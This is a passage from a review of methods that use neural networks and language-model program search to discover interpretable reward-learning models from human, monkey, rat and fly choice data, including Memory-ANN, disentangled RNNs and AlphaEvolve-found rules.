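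The effect was stronger in animals that performed better (ρ = 0.62, P = 0.008). These values correspond to a sample of about 17 animals, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.85, so the strength of the relationship is very uncertain. One possible reason for the relationship is that indifference lies halfway between the model-free response, which is usually wrong after a rare transition, and the planner's response.

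This setpoint reflects which choice gets credit for the reward, not how much the rat values the reward. The same reward strongly shifts the rat's preference after a common transition, so the rat evidently wants it. The pattern also depends on both the reward and the state in which it arrived, so it isn't a habit.

### Networks with more than one unit

In a network with two units, a logit no longer describes the whole state, so Ji-An and colleagues draw a vector field, a map with one unit on each axis and arrows that show where each type of trial moves the state. They tie each unit to one option at the output, so each axis can be read as the preference for that option.

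In the vector field of a delta rule, every arrow runs parallel to an axis, because only the chosen option's value changes. In a two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices, the arrows for rewarded trials tilt slightly, because the preference for the unchosen option decays a little. The arrows for unrewarded trials lead to the diagonal, where the two preferences are equal. After an unrewarded choice of A, the preference for A therefore moves towards the preference for B, whereas ordinary forgetting would move it towards zero.

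To test this, Ji-An and colleagues wrote the drift into a classical model. If A is chosen and goes unrewarded, Q_B stays the same and Q_A changes by

Q_A ← Q_A + α₀(Q_B − Q_A)

where α₀ is the drift rate. If A is rewarded, Q_A shrinks by a constant factor and then gains 1, while Q_B falls by a small fixed amount. This model predicted the monkeys' choices better than models with ordinary forgetting, and nearly as well as the two-unit network. It has only four parameters, including the inverse temperature, so most of what the network had learned from dozens of weights fits into one short rule. But the idea for the rule came from the same dataset as the test, which contains only two monkeys. The rule may not hold for others.

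The drift also makes Q_A hard to interpret as an estimate of reward. If Q_A is 0.8, Q_B is 0.4 and the drift rate is 0.5, an unrewarded choice of A lowers Q_A to 0.6, as one would expect. Further failures bring it closer to 0.4 but never make B the better option. But if Q_A is 0.2 and Q_B is 0.6, an unrewarded choice of A *raises* Q_A to 0.4, which no sensible estimate of A's reward would do. A more natural reading is that missed rewards make the monkey less sure which option is better, and the model can only represent this through its two values because it has no separate variable for confidence.

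For networks with more units, Ji-An and colleagues use dynamical regression. For each type of trial, they approximate the change in preference for option i as a weighted sum of all the current preferences:

ΔP_i ≈ b₀ + b₁P₁ + b₂P₂ + …

In a delta rule, only the constant b₀ and the weight on the option's own preference can be nonzero. For the monkey's network, the regression also finds a positive weight on the other option's preference after unrewarded trials, which is the drift described above. Because the regression is linear, it can't capture one of the patterns in the phase portraits, a learning rate that varies with preference.

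The regressions on human data also showed effects that standard models lack. In the three-option reversal task, an outcome changed people's preferences for all three options, but it affected the chosen option differently from the other two. In the four-armed bandit, a high payoff sometimes lowered the preference for the options not chosen. In the original two-stage task, the preference for a rewarded choice drifted towards a level that depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. Adding these effects to classical models improved their predictions.

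In the improved model for the three-option task, each outcome has a "reward utility", a number towards which the option's value moves. Ji-An and colleagues treat it as equivalent to a setpoint. A habit would affect this number, as well as what the outcome is worth. If someone repeated every choice regardless of the outcome, fitting the model to their choices would give both winning and losing a high utility for the chosen option, so only the difference between the two utilities reflects the reward.

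### Networks built to be readable

The units of an ordinary network don't necessarily correspond to psychological variables. A network that imitates a delta-rule learner could represent Q_A and Q_B, or their sum and difference. The predictions would be identical, because each pair can be calculated from the other.

Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, deal with this by charging the network for the information it uses. Their disentangled RNN has five latent variables, the numbers it carries from trial to trial. A separate small network updates each one, moving it part of the way towards a target as in the delta rule. Before any latent variable passes to the next trial, and before any input reaches an update network, it goes through a bottleneck that multiplies it by a learned factor m and adds random noise of learned size σ. For a number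 z, the bottleneck costs

½(m²z² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This is zero only if m is 0 and σ is 1, in which case the output is pure noise and the bottleneck is closed. Letting a z of 1 through almost intact, with m at 1 and σ at 0.1, costs about 2.3. Training then minimises

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum of the bottleneck costs)

so a bottleneck stays open only if it improves the predictions enough to pay for itself. This makes the Q-values cheaper than their sum and difference. Q_A can be updated from the choice, the reward and its own old value, but to update the sum, the network also needs the difference, and vice versa.

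Miller and colleagues first tested the method on simulated players whose rules they knew, using 500,000 choices from each. For a delta-rule player, two of the trained network's five latent variables were open. These two closely followed the player's two Q-values, and each changed only after the player chose the corresponding option.

The other player was an actor-critic, which also tracks two numbers. The first is the average recent reward, regardless of which option earned it. The second is a tendency to choose one option over the other. It shifts towards an option when that option's reward exceeds the average and away from it when the reward falls short. The network recovered this structure too, with one variable that responded only to rewards and another that depended on the choice, the reward and the first variable. The variable that drives choice therefore need not be a value. In an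 actor-critic, it responds to reward, so it is more than a habit, but it doesn't estimate how much reward either option gives.

The result depends on λ. When Miller and colleagues set it too high, the networks were simpler than the true player and predicted worse. When they set it too low, the networks kept unnecessary bottlenecks open. At intermediate values, the simplest networks that still predicted well had the right structure.

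They then fitted disentangled RNNs to the choices of 20 rats playing a two-armed bandit with drifting payoffs. Researchers had already worked hard to model these rats by hand, and their best model had a fast reward-seeking part, a slower perseverative part and a very slow part resembling the gambler's fallacy. With the smallest λ, the disentangled RNNs predicted the rats' choices slightly better than this model and about as well as a standard RNN.

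In Miller and colleagues' networks for one example rat, a high λ produced a single latent variable that mixed reward-seeking with perseveration. A lower λ added a slow, purely perseverative variable, although the first, faster variable still contained some perseveration. A still lower λ added a third, very slow variable that changed how the other two were updated. The second variable is clearly a habit. The first is partly a value and partly a habit at every setting, and the third is neither, since it mostly regulates learning. The slow part of the hand-built model, by contrast, acts directly on choice. Miller and colleagues say that the method generates hypotheses, which are not guaranteed to match what happens in the brain.

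### Evidence from dopamine and from newer networks

Brain recordings are one way to check whether a latent variable is a value. Dopamine responses to reward often resemble prediction errors, which depend on how much reward the animal expected. In *Simultaneous modeling of behavior and dopamine with disentangled RNNs*, Jain, Daw and colleagues (2025) trained a disentangled RNN on the choices of mice in a two-armed bandit task. They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict dopamine activity from the first network's latent variables and the current choice and reward. The second network could use any of the latent variables, but it relied on the same ones that predicted choice. Its squared error was 25% lower than that of a baseline given only whether the mouse had been rewarded.

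So these variables probably carry some information about expected reward, but they could still be partly habits. Mice tend to repeat choices that pay off, so a record of recent choices would also help to predict dopamine. The network also predicted choices slightly less well than a delta rule with forgetting. It gave the mouse's choice a typical probability of 0.602, compared with 0.617 for the delta rule.

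Other researchers make only part of the model flexible. *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* (2025) models how mice learn a sensory task. In the model, choice depends on a readable weighted sum, and a neural network determines only how the weights change with experience. The researchers therefore know in advance what the variables mean and have to discover only the learning rule. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* (2025) reports latent variables that match the structure of a complex task done by 41 people. However, the researchers had first trained the network on data simulated from a hand-built model, so some of the structure may have come from that hand-built model. Hoxha and Urai (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Trial-to-Trial Variability in Perceptual Decision-Making*, extended the method to reaction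 times, but so far only with simulated data.

### Do different networks find the same variables?

Miller and colleagues also fitted ordinary two-unit networks, like those of Ji-An and colleagues, to their simulated players. The two units often matched the delta-rule player's two Q-values, but they did not match the actor-critic's variables, and each unit's update depended on the other unit as well as on the choice and the reward. Yet these networks predicted the actor-critic's choices almost as well as larger ones did. A network can therefore be nearly as accurate as possible even when its units correspond to none of the player's real variables. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that tying each unit to one option, as Ji-An and colleagues do, may help. But that constraint would be wrong for an actor-critic, because its average reward belongs to neither option.

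In real animals, both approaches find perseveration alongside the effects of reward, and that the same outcome can change an animal's preference by different amounts at different times. They differ on what determines the size of the change. In the monkey's one-unit network, it depends on the current preference, while in the example rat it depends on a separate, very slow variable. Ordinary networks with three or more units also predicted Miller and colleagues' rats better than two-unit networks did, although one or two units were enough for the rats that Ji-An and colleagues studied. The species and tasks differ, so the disagreement could come from the animals as much as from the networks.

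Methods that search for models written as computer programs also give mixed results. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), two such methods produced structurally different models of a planning task. On a learning task, both added forgetting, but one applied it only to the unchosen options and the other to all options.

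## Which assumption of the classical learning rule fails?

A classical model makes several assumptions, so when it predicts badly we can't tell which of them is wrong. Hybrid models let researchers test the assumptions separately. The modeller replaces one equation with a neural network that receives the same inputs but can learn almost any function of them, then refits the whole model and checks whether predictions of held-out data improve. If they do, the old equation was too rigid. If they don't, and there were enough data to train the network, no other equation with those inputs would have done much better. The modeller can then try giving the network more information.

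### An earlier test on gambles

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used this method on risky choice, where people choose between two gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities. Their dataset, choices13k, has more than 13,000 pairs of gambles, and their main analysis used 9,831 of them. The largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300.

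The simplest theory of risky choice says that people multiply each payoff by its probability and add up the results. Expected utility theory replaces each payoff x with its utility u(x), which is what the payoff is worth to the person:

V(A) = Σ u(xᵢ)pᵢ

Theorists have proposed many formulas for u. Peterson and colleagues used a neural network to learn it, and the learned curve closely resembled theirs. Each extra dollar added less to u than the one before, and the curve had a different shape for losses than for gains. Given enough data, the learned curve predicted choices better than any of the formulas. The model's predicted choice matched that of the majority of participants in 81.4% of problems.

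Also learning how people weight probabilities raised this to 82.3%. Letting a network value each gamble as a whole, by any formula, reduced the prediction error further. The largest improvement came from dropping the assumption that people value each gamble separately. A network that received both gambles at once predicted the majority choice in 84.8% of problems.

Peterson and colleagues then looked for which part of this extra information mattered. Predictions hardly improved when a payoff's utility could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, but they improved markedly when it could also depend on the payoffs of the competing gamble. A readable model with two utility curves and two ways of weighting probabilities reached 84.2%. One utility curve treats gains and losses alike, and the other gives losses more weight. The model blends the two according to what both gambles offer,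 so the utility of losing $10 can change from one pair of gambles to another.

*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to be careful with this result. The choices13k participants were online workers, and networks trained on their choices predicted laboratory participants' choices poorly. A network trained on laboratory data also predicted the online choices poorly, with a mean squared error about five times as large as on the laboratory data (0.0277 compared with 0.0053). When one gamble was clearly better, the online workers chose it less often than the laboratory participants did. Thomas and colleagues closed more than half of the gap by adding noise to the laboratory network's predictions and treating 28% of the online workers as guessing.

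Guessing could also explain part of the improvement from considering both gambles together. If 28% of people guess, only about 86% will choose the better gamble, even when it is obviously better. A network that receives both gambles can learn this ceiling, whereas a softmax over two separate values can't easily produce it. Peterson and colleagues found that problems with a clearly inferior gamble were among those the older theories predicted worst. A flexible component can improve predictions by making up for a mistake elsewhere in the model, so an improvement doesn't prove that the equation the component replaced was wrong.

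### From the delta rule to an unconstrained network

Eckstein and colleagues extended the method to learning from reward. Their 862 participants made 617,871 valid choices in 4,134 blocks of the four-armed drifting bandit. Each block had its own payoff schedule, which gave the networks more varied behaviour to learn from. The accuracy figures below cover only the 86 test participants, but the later comparisons with people's behaviour use all 862.

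Eckstein and colleagues started with Best RL, the best of the 48 classical models. Its reward module is a delta rule with forgetting, and its action module gives a fixed bonus or penalty for repeating the last choice. The model adds the two modules' outputs before the softmax. The team then built three hybrid models, named after artificial neural networks (ANNs), each with fewer restrictions than Best RL, and compared them with a plain RNN.

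| Model | What determines the new value of the chosen option | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best RL | Its old value and the reward, by the delta rule | 60.6% |
| RL-ANN | Its old value and the reward, by any rule | 60.8% |
| Context-ANN | The same, plus the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Memory-ANN | The reward and a memory of earlier rewards | 68.3% |
| Plain RNN | No separate values; one memory holds both choices and rewards | 68.3% |

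Eckstein and colleagues describe these figures as the percentage of choices predicted correctly, but they calculate them as e to the power of minus the average NLL. Each figure is therefore the typical probability a model gave to the option the person chose, and guessing would score 25%. Counting how often people chose the option to which the model gave the highest probability could produce different numbers.

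RL-ANN replaces the delta rule with a network that receives only the reward and the chosen option's old value. The network learned something close to the delta rule, although it could have learned to respond more to good surprises than to bad ones, or to treat 90 points as hardly better than 80. The new value rose almost linearly with both the reward and the old value, unlike the curved updates that tiny RNNs revealed in monkeys. RL-ANN's small lead over Best RL was not statistically significant (P = 0.12). On this task, then, replacing the delta rule with another rule that uses the same two inputs would not help.

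Eckstein and colleagues also tried classical models in which surprising outcomes temporarily raise the learning rate. These models store one extra number, the current learning rate. They predicted choices slightly better than Best RL but still far worse than the plain RNN.

Context-ANN lets the update depend on the other options' values, so winning 50 points could have a different effect when the alternatives are worth about 10 points than when they are worth about 90. Its action module also receives the repetition bonuses of all four options. These changes closed about three fifths of the gap to the plain RNN, so assuming that each option's value changes independently of the others does reduce accuracy.

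The remaining gap comes from another classical assumption, that Q-values both guide the next choice and serve as the only record of past rewards. An option with a Q-value of 50 might have paid about 50 points every time, or it might have alternated between 20 and 80, and a classical model cannot distinguish the two histories. Memory-ANN separates these roles by giving each module a memory that influences later updates, while separate numbers drive choice directly. With this change, the hybrid model predicted as well as the plain RNN (P = 0.75 for the difference).

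Memory-ANN's reward module receives neither the old value of the chosen option nor the values of the other options, yet Memory-ANN predicts choices better than Context-ANN. Context-ANN may therefore have been using the other options' values partly as a rough record of earlier outcomes in the block.

Several classical assumptions survived. In Memory-ANN, the reward module receives no information about which option produced a reward, and the action module receives no information about rewards. The model adds the two modules' outputs, uses the same update for every option, and lets unchosen values decay at a constant rate. The plain RNN has none of these restrictions and still predicts no better than Memory-ANN. Eckstein and colleagues also found no restriction whose removal improved Memory-ANN. This supports the old idea that the effects of reward and repetition are separate and add together.

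The plain RNN might outperform Memory-ANN with more data. The RNN's advantage over Best RL grew as Eckstein and colleagues increased the amount of training data, and a larger dataset might reveal interactions between choices and rewards that Memory-ANN can't represent. More elaborate sequence models, including transformers, gave qualitatively similar results on the existing data.

Which changes help may also depend on the task. *Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Reveal Flexible Context-Dependent Information Processing in Reversal Learning* (2025) reports that a Context-ANN predicted people's choices better than classical models. In *Interpretable Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Discover Cognitive Strategies Underlying Flexible Reversal Learning* (2025), which covers humans and other primates, Context-ANN was the most accurate of several hybrid variants. In many reversal tasks, one option becomes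 good exactly when the other becomes bad, so the value of the alternative is unusually informative, whereas the four payoffs in the drifting bandit change independently.

### How Memory-ANN turns rewards into values

After each choice, Memory-ANN's reward module makes two calculations:

s ← tanh(W₁[r, s] + b₁)

Q ← W₂s + b₂

The memory s is a list of 32 numbers. The first line combines the latest reward r with the old memory, using fitted weights W₁ and b₁, and tanh keeps each number between −1 and 1. The second line calculates the chosen option's new Q-value from the updated memory. Neither line uses the option's old Q-value, so the model has no prediction error.

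If an option yields 60 points, a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.5 would raise its value from 20 to 40, or lower it from 80 to 70. Memory-ANN would give the option the same new value in both cases, provided the reward memory was the same. Past rewards still affect the new value, but through a memory of rewards from all the options together.

When Eckstein and colleagues fed the trained module different rewards, the Q-value always rose with the number of points, but it followed an S-shaped curve that was steeper in some parts of the range than in others. They used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which a set of numbers varies, to see how the memory changed the curve. The main direction controlled the curve's steepness, which they interpret as sensitivity to reward. This sensitivity rose slightly after large rewards and fell slightly after small ones. When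 it was high, people were more likely to repeat a choice that had earned many points and less likely to repeat one that had earned few.

People also responded faster when the model's estimate of their sensitivity was higher. Response times weren't in the training data, so this is some evidence that the memory tracks a real change in the participants. Because Eckstein and colleagues measured both quantities relative to each person's average in a block, the relationship can't simply come from some people being both faster and more sensitive than others.

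The reward memory also changes over a block. Eckstein and colleagues started the module with a fresh memory and gave it the same reward repeatedly. The resulting Q-value was lower on early trials than on later ones. A low value for the chosen option makes switching more likely, because the values of the unchosen options drift back to a fixed starting value. The model can therefore explore more early in a block and less later.

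Earlier rewards can also have a long-lasting effect. In another test, Eckstein and colleagues put the memory into an extreme state with a long series of identical rewards, then switched to a different reward. The Q-value for this new reward depended strongly on the earlier series, and the difference took up to several dozen trials to disappear. Some parts of the memory mostly reflected the last few rewards, while others reflected the whole history, which the model could use to estimate how high rewards had been across the block.

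### Checking the models in open-loop simulation

Memory-ANN's better predictions don't guarantee that it would behave like a person if it played the game itself. Eckstein and colleagues therefore ran each model on the participants' payoff schedules, letting it respond to its own choices.

They first looked at what people did after choosing the same option twice in a row. Suppose the second payoff is 60 points. With a starting value of 50 and a learning rate of 0.5, a delta rule values the option at 52.5 if the first payoff was 40 and at 62.5 if it was 80. The rule therefore predicts that people are more likely to choose the option again after a fall in payoff than after a rise. People did the opposite, as if they expected a rise to continue. Context-ANN and Memory-ANN predicted this, but Best RL and RL-ANN did not.

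In this task, a rise in an option's payoff doesn't predict another rise. Each option's average moves at random, with a slight pull towards 50 points, and individual payoffs scatter around it. So the earlier payoff of 80 is weak evidence that the option is better than its latest payoff suggests. The delta rule's response is more sensible here than the participants'.

Eckstein and colleagues also compared longer patterns of choices. People often kept choosing one option for many trials (AAAA) and occasionally switched briefly to trying all four in turn (ABCD).

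| | People | RL-ANN | Context-ANN | Memory-ANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a run on one option, in trials | 6.9 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Average number of cycles through all four options | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Compressibility | 1.73 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.74 |

Compressibility measures how much repeated structure a sequence has. A value of 1.73 means that when both are compressed by a standard algorithm, a random sequence of choices is 1.73 times as long as the person's. Memory-ANN matched people on this measure and did not differ significantly from them in run length. It produced fewer cycles than people did, though it came closer than the other two hybrid models.

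The cycles matter because a softmax would treat many of these exploratory choices as random. Luo and colleagues used networks to look for structure in exploration, but those networks had no record of earlier free choices, so they could not have found such cycles.

Some of the patterns that Memory-ANN reproduces may not be part of how people learn from reward. The participants were online workers on a fixed hourly wage, and some of the cycles could come from pressing the four keys in order with little thought. Participants are unlikely to have guessed throughout, because they earned more reward than expected by chance in 4,085 of the 4,134 blocks.

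### What the new Q-values mean

Memory-ANN might seem ideal for working out what people want, because it predicts as well as an unconstrained RNN and, unlike the RNN, has a separate path from rewards to choices. In this path, a larger reward leads to a higher Q-value. If we didn't know whether participants wanted high or low scores, this would be evidence that they wanted high ones.

But the Q-value is no longer a stable estimate of the reward an option brings. The same 70 points can produce a low value early in a block and a higher one later, or different values after a period of high rewards and a period of low rewards. If the person hasn't chosen an option recently, its value mostly reflects how long ago they last chose it, because the value drifts towards the same starting point whatever rewards the option used to bring. Best RL has the same kind of forgetting, so it shares this last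 problem.

A change in the Q-values can also have more than one explanation. The hybrid models have no separate inverse temperature, so the scale of the Q-values determines how consistently they choose the best option. If two options have Q-values of 1 and 2 and a steeper reward curve doubles the difference, the choice probabilities change exactly as they would if the inverse temperature had doubled. The person may now care more about points, or may care as much as before but choose less randomly.

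The preference for rising payoffs is just as ambiguous. Someone who stays with an option after its payoff rises may mistakenly expect another rise, or may simply like improvement. Memory-ANN represents either the belief or the preference as a higher Q-value. Knowing how rewards affect choices is therefore not enough to identify preferences.

### Networks that estimate a classical model's parameters

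Classical models usually assume that a person's learning rate and inverse temperature stay constant throughout an experiment. In *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters*, Ger, Nachmani and colleagues (2024) relaxed this assumption but kept the delta rule. They simulated 2,000 delta-rule learners, each playing ten blocks of 100 trials on a two-armed bandit. A learner's parameters had a small chance of changing on every trial.

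They then trained an RNN on these artificial players. After each choice and reward, it had to estimate the player's current parameters and predict the next choice. Because the players were simulated, the researchers knew the correct parameters and could generate as much training data as they wanted. After training, they fixed the network's weights and applied it to data from people without further fitting.

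The network predicted the choices of 30 new simulated players better than both a delta rule with constant parameters and a standard statistical method for tracking gradual changes. It also estimated the inverse temperature more accurately than either, but its estimates of the learning rate were not significantly better.

Ger and colleagues next applied the method to the 101 people in Dezfouli and colleagues' snack experiment, adding a parameter for the tendency to repeat the last choice. The network predicted choices better than the same classical model with constant parameters, mainly for people with depression or bipolar disorder, but worse than an RNN trained directly on people's choices. They also applied the method to 44 people in another bandit experiment, using a more elaborate classical model. There, the network's predictive accuracy did not differ significantly from that of an RNN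 trained on people's choices.

For the bipolar group in the snack experiment, the estimated tendency to repeat was lower and more variable than for the healthy group. Ger and colleagues suggest that this might reflect the instability of the disorder. But the estimates depend on the simulated players, and none of these matched the lengths of successive runs, as Dezfouli and colleagues had found people in the bipolar group tended to do. The network could therefore only represent a long run followed by rapid alternation as a change in the tendency to repeat, even if the person was following one constant rule. The simulated players also never became less likely to choose a button after winning with it, as the healthy people in that experiment did.

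The estimated parameters can also do little more than describe what someone has just done. In the second experiment, Ger and colleagues found 32 occasions when a person left the better option straight after it had paid off. The estimate of how strongly value guides choice fell from 2.1 to 1.4 right after the switch. The network could have produced this drop simply because random players make such switches more often, so the drop doesn't show that the person had become more random. Ger and colleagues acknowledge that their method may predict poorly if people follow a substantially different model. They propose training on several kinds of artificial player, including some that switch from one model to another.

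Another way to depend less on artificial players is to continue training on human data. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) did this for concept learning. They first trained a network on simulated data to imitate a Bayesian model, then trained it further on human answers. This second stage can change any of the original assumptions.

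In one task, people saw a few numbers produced by a hidden program and judged which other numbers it might produce. The Bayesian model considers 5,084 possible rules, such as "multiples of 10" or "numbers between 50 and 60". On new sets of numbers, its predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with people's judgments, compared with 0.81 for the network after both stages of training and 0.54 for a network trained only on human answers. The artificial data were therefore useful even though the theory behind them was partly wrong.

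Lake and colleagues also relaxed the Bayesian model one part at a time. Fitting the prior plausibility of each rule to the data raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.67. When they also dropped the assumption that a rule produces all its numbers equally often, the correlation rose to 0.78. Most of the original model's error in this task therefore came from how it connected rules to numbers rather than from the prior plausibility it gave each rule.

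## Can the extra accuracy be turned back into readable equations?

Memory-ANN helps locate the mistake in the classical rule, but its reward memory is a list of 32 numbers that nobody can read as an equation. Ji-An and colleagues did derive a four-parameter rule from a network, but only by studying plots and writing the rule themselves. Some researchers have tried to automate that step by having language models write candidate choice models as short computer programs and keeping the ones that predict best. Others use an accurate predictor to find the choices that an existing theory gets wrong, then repair the theory by hand.

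### Evolving programs

Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, adapted FunSearch, a tool in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and the best versions survive. Here each program is a choice model with its own rule for what to store from one trial to the next. One round of the search has four steps:

1. The language model reads some of the better programs found so far and writes a changed version.
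2. An optimiser fits the new program's free numbers, such as learning rates, to each subject separately.
3. The fitted program predicts sessions that the optimiser did not use, which gives it a score.
4. The program joins the pool, where a higher score makes it more likely to serve as a starting point for later rewrites.

The language model therefore proposes only the form of the equations, and the subjects' choices determine the numbers.

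Castro and colleagues ran this search on bandit data from humans, rats and fruit flies, and for each species it found programs that predicted better than the best hand-built model. Neural networks still predicted better than these programs. An earlier version of the work, *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025), used only rat data and found that a simple network significantly outperformed both the hand-built model and the discovered programs.

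Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, closed most of this gap with a stronger search tool, AlphaEvolve. They ran it for 100,000 steps on half of the subjects in each of five datasets, then scored the best programs on the other half. The datasets include Eckstein and colleagues' four-armed bandit data and Miller and colleagues' rat data. The scores below are percentage-point differences in the typical probability a model gave to the subject's choice.

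| Task | Program minus best hand-built model | Program minus RNN |
|---|---|---|
| Human four-armed bandit | 5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rat two-armed bandit | 0.50 | No significant difference |
| Fruit fly two-armed bandit | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Monkey three-armed bandit | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| Rat two-stage task | 1.4 | 0.17 |

For the human data, the programs recover nearly nine tenths of the RNN's advantage in accuracy over the hand-built model. The comparison somewhat favors the programs, because their parameters were fitted separately to each person while everyone shared one RNN. The programs also beat the RNN on the monkey data, but this is weak evidence for them because that RNN did worse than the hand-built model, probably for lack of data.

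These best-fitting programs are hardly readable, though. They have about three times as many stored variables as the hand-built models, and one of them stores 20, with several overlapping versions of the prediction error. Kasenberg and colleagues therefore ran a second search, which looked for simpler programs that kept at least a set share of the gain over the hand-built model. They measured simplicity by Halstead effort, a rough estimate of how hard a program is to understand:

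effort = (n₁/2) × (N₂/n₂) × (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of different operators (such as +) and different operands (such as Q), and N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of operators and operands, including repeats. If we ignore brackets, the delta rule Q ← Q + α(r − Q) scores about 84, and Q ← r scores about 2.

| Minimum share of the gain kept | Effort, compared with the best-fitting program | Kasenberg and colleagues' experience of reading them |
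|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.8% | Readily understandable |
| 75% | 14% | Fully understandable with moderate effort |
| 90% | 30% | Often not fully understandable |

The simplest programs needed only 59% of the effort of the hand-built models and still predicted better, so a readable program can keep perhaps half of the extra accuracy. Half is about three points for the human bandit, which is worth having, but only about a quarter of a point for the rat bandit.

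### What the program for people computes

The programs for the four-armed bandit looked at first like ordinary delta rules. Kasenberg and colleagues then removed or simplified the operations one at a time, to see which of them mattered, and found that they could replace the gradual update of the chosen option's value with a plain copy of the last payoff. If a person chooses A and earns r, the update is

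Q_A ← r

Q_j ← Q_j + φ(m − Q_j) for every other option j

where m is a running average of recent rewards from all the options, and φ is the rate at which the other values drift towards it.

Eckstein and colleagues found that people are more likely to stay with an option whose payoff has risen to 60 than with one whose payoff has fallen to 60, and this rule can explain why. Suppose all the values and the average start at 50. After each payoff, the average moves halfway to it, and the values of the other options then move a fifth of the way to the average. If A pays 40 and then 60, Q_A is 60 and the other values end at 49.7. If A pays 80 and then 60, Q_A is again 60, but the other values end at 54.9. A's lead is about twice as large after the rise as after the fall, although the rule doesn't assume that people expect trends to continue or prefer improving payoffs.

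The rule also implies that only the latest reward encourages people to repeat a choice. Earlier rewards should encourage switching, even if they came from the same option, because they raise the values of the alternatives but do not affect the value of the chosen one. Kasenberg and colleagues tested this with a regression on the last ten trials. They found that the latest reward promoted repetition and that rewards from two to ten trials back promoted switching.

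In two of the programs, perseveration, the tendency to repeat an option, could also drop to zero as soon as the person chose something else. In the usual models, the longer someone has stayed with an option, the more likely they are to return to it after a single switch. In the data, this probability rose for runs of up to about five choices and then declined, as the programs' reset rule predicts.

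Nobody had reported these patterns before, which is good evidence that we can learn something from reading a program. But Kasenberg and colleagues found them in the same dataset they had used to generate the programs. They calculated the return probabilities from all the participants combined, including those used in the search, and they kept the reset rule in their final summary program partly because it reproduced those probabilities. A new experiment would be a stronger test.

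Q_A is easy to interpret as a reward term, since more points make the person more likely to repeat A. The other values are harder to interpret. After a long run on A, Q_B reflects almost none of the rewards from B. It could represent a mistaken belief that the rewards of all the options rise and fall together, or it could be the standard by which the person judges A, in which case it is not a value of B.

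### Asking a language model for whole models

Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, tried a much shorter search, called GeCCo. They give a language model a description of the task, some participants' data, a code template and formatting instructions, and ask for three different cognitive models. An optimiser fits each one to a second group of participants. The next prompt includes the best model so far and a list of the parameters already tried. After ten rounds, they test the best model on a third group. The procedure takes at most eight hours per task on four graphics processors, using openly available language models with no further training.

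Rmus and colleagues compared the results with the best hand-built model for each task, using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is twice the total NLL plus a penalty for each parameter. They also compared them with Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*). The NLLs below are totals per participant, and lower is better in every column.

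| Task | Hand-built, BIC | GeCCo, BIC | Centaur, NLL | GeCCo, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between rated products | 52.0 | 39.4 | 15.4 | 15.1 |
| Two-armed bandit showing both outcomes | 85.2 | 78.0 | 53.6 | 26.2 |
| Two-stage task | 437.4 | 432.5 | 206.0 | 214.1 |
| Learning with a working-memory load | 275.2 | 267.3 | 127.4 | 120.7 |

On the two-stage task, neither difference is statistically significant. On the bandit task, GeCCo's model has half of Centaur's NLL. It has five parameters, so its BIC and NLL imply a penalty of about 5.1 per parameter. At the same penalty, the hand-built model, which has six parameters, would have an NLL of about 27, also about half of Centaur's. Most of GeCCo's BIC lead over the hand-built model therefore comes from having one parameter fewer.

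The likely reason is that both readable models had parameters fitted to the same choices used to compute the NLL, while Centaur predicted them without such fitting. Rmus and colleagues treat Centaur as a stand-in for the noise ceiling and conclude that their models capture most of what is predictable. That conclusion doesn't follow if an ordinary classical model can beat the supposed ceiling by so much. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, also consider such models useful for estimating noise ceilings, but only for the kinds of experiment the models were trained on.

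The bandit program is easy to read. For each option, it keeps one number learned from outcomes the person received and a second learned from outcomes the person saw but missed by choosing the other option. The softmax uses their sum. Rmus and colleagues suggest that the second number may capture regret and relief.

However, the sum is not an estimate of reward, because it also reflects a habit of repeating choices. Suppose B always gives a reward of 1. While the person chooses A but sees B's reward, B's second number climbs to 1. If the person then switches to B, the second number stays the same and the first also climbs to 1, so the total approaches 2 even though B's reward hasn't changed. The extra 1 makes the person more likely to stay with B, which may be why the program predicts well without a separate perseveration term.

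### Finding the choices a theory misses

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths proposed a more modest use of a black-box model in 2020, which they called scientific regret minimisation. A modeller who wants to improve a theory can look at the choices it predicted worst, but many of these will be random slips that no theory could have predicted. The method therefore ranks choices by how much better the black box did:

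regret = ln P(choice, black box) − ln P(choice, theory)

Suppose a theory gave each of two choices a probability of only 0.2. If the black box gave the first 0.25, the regret is 0.22 and the choice was probably noise. If it gave the second 0.9, the regret is 1.5 and the modeller has a pattern to look for.

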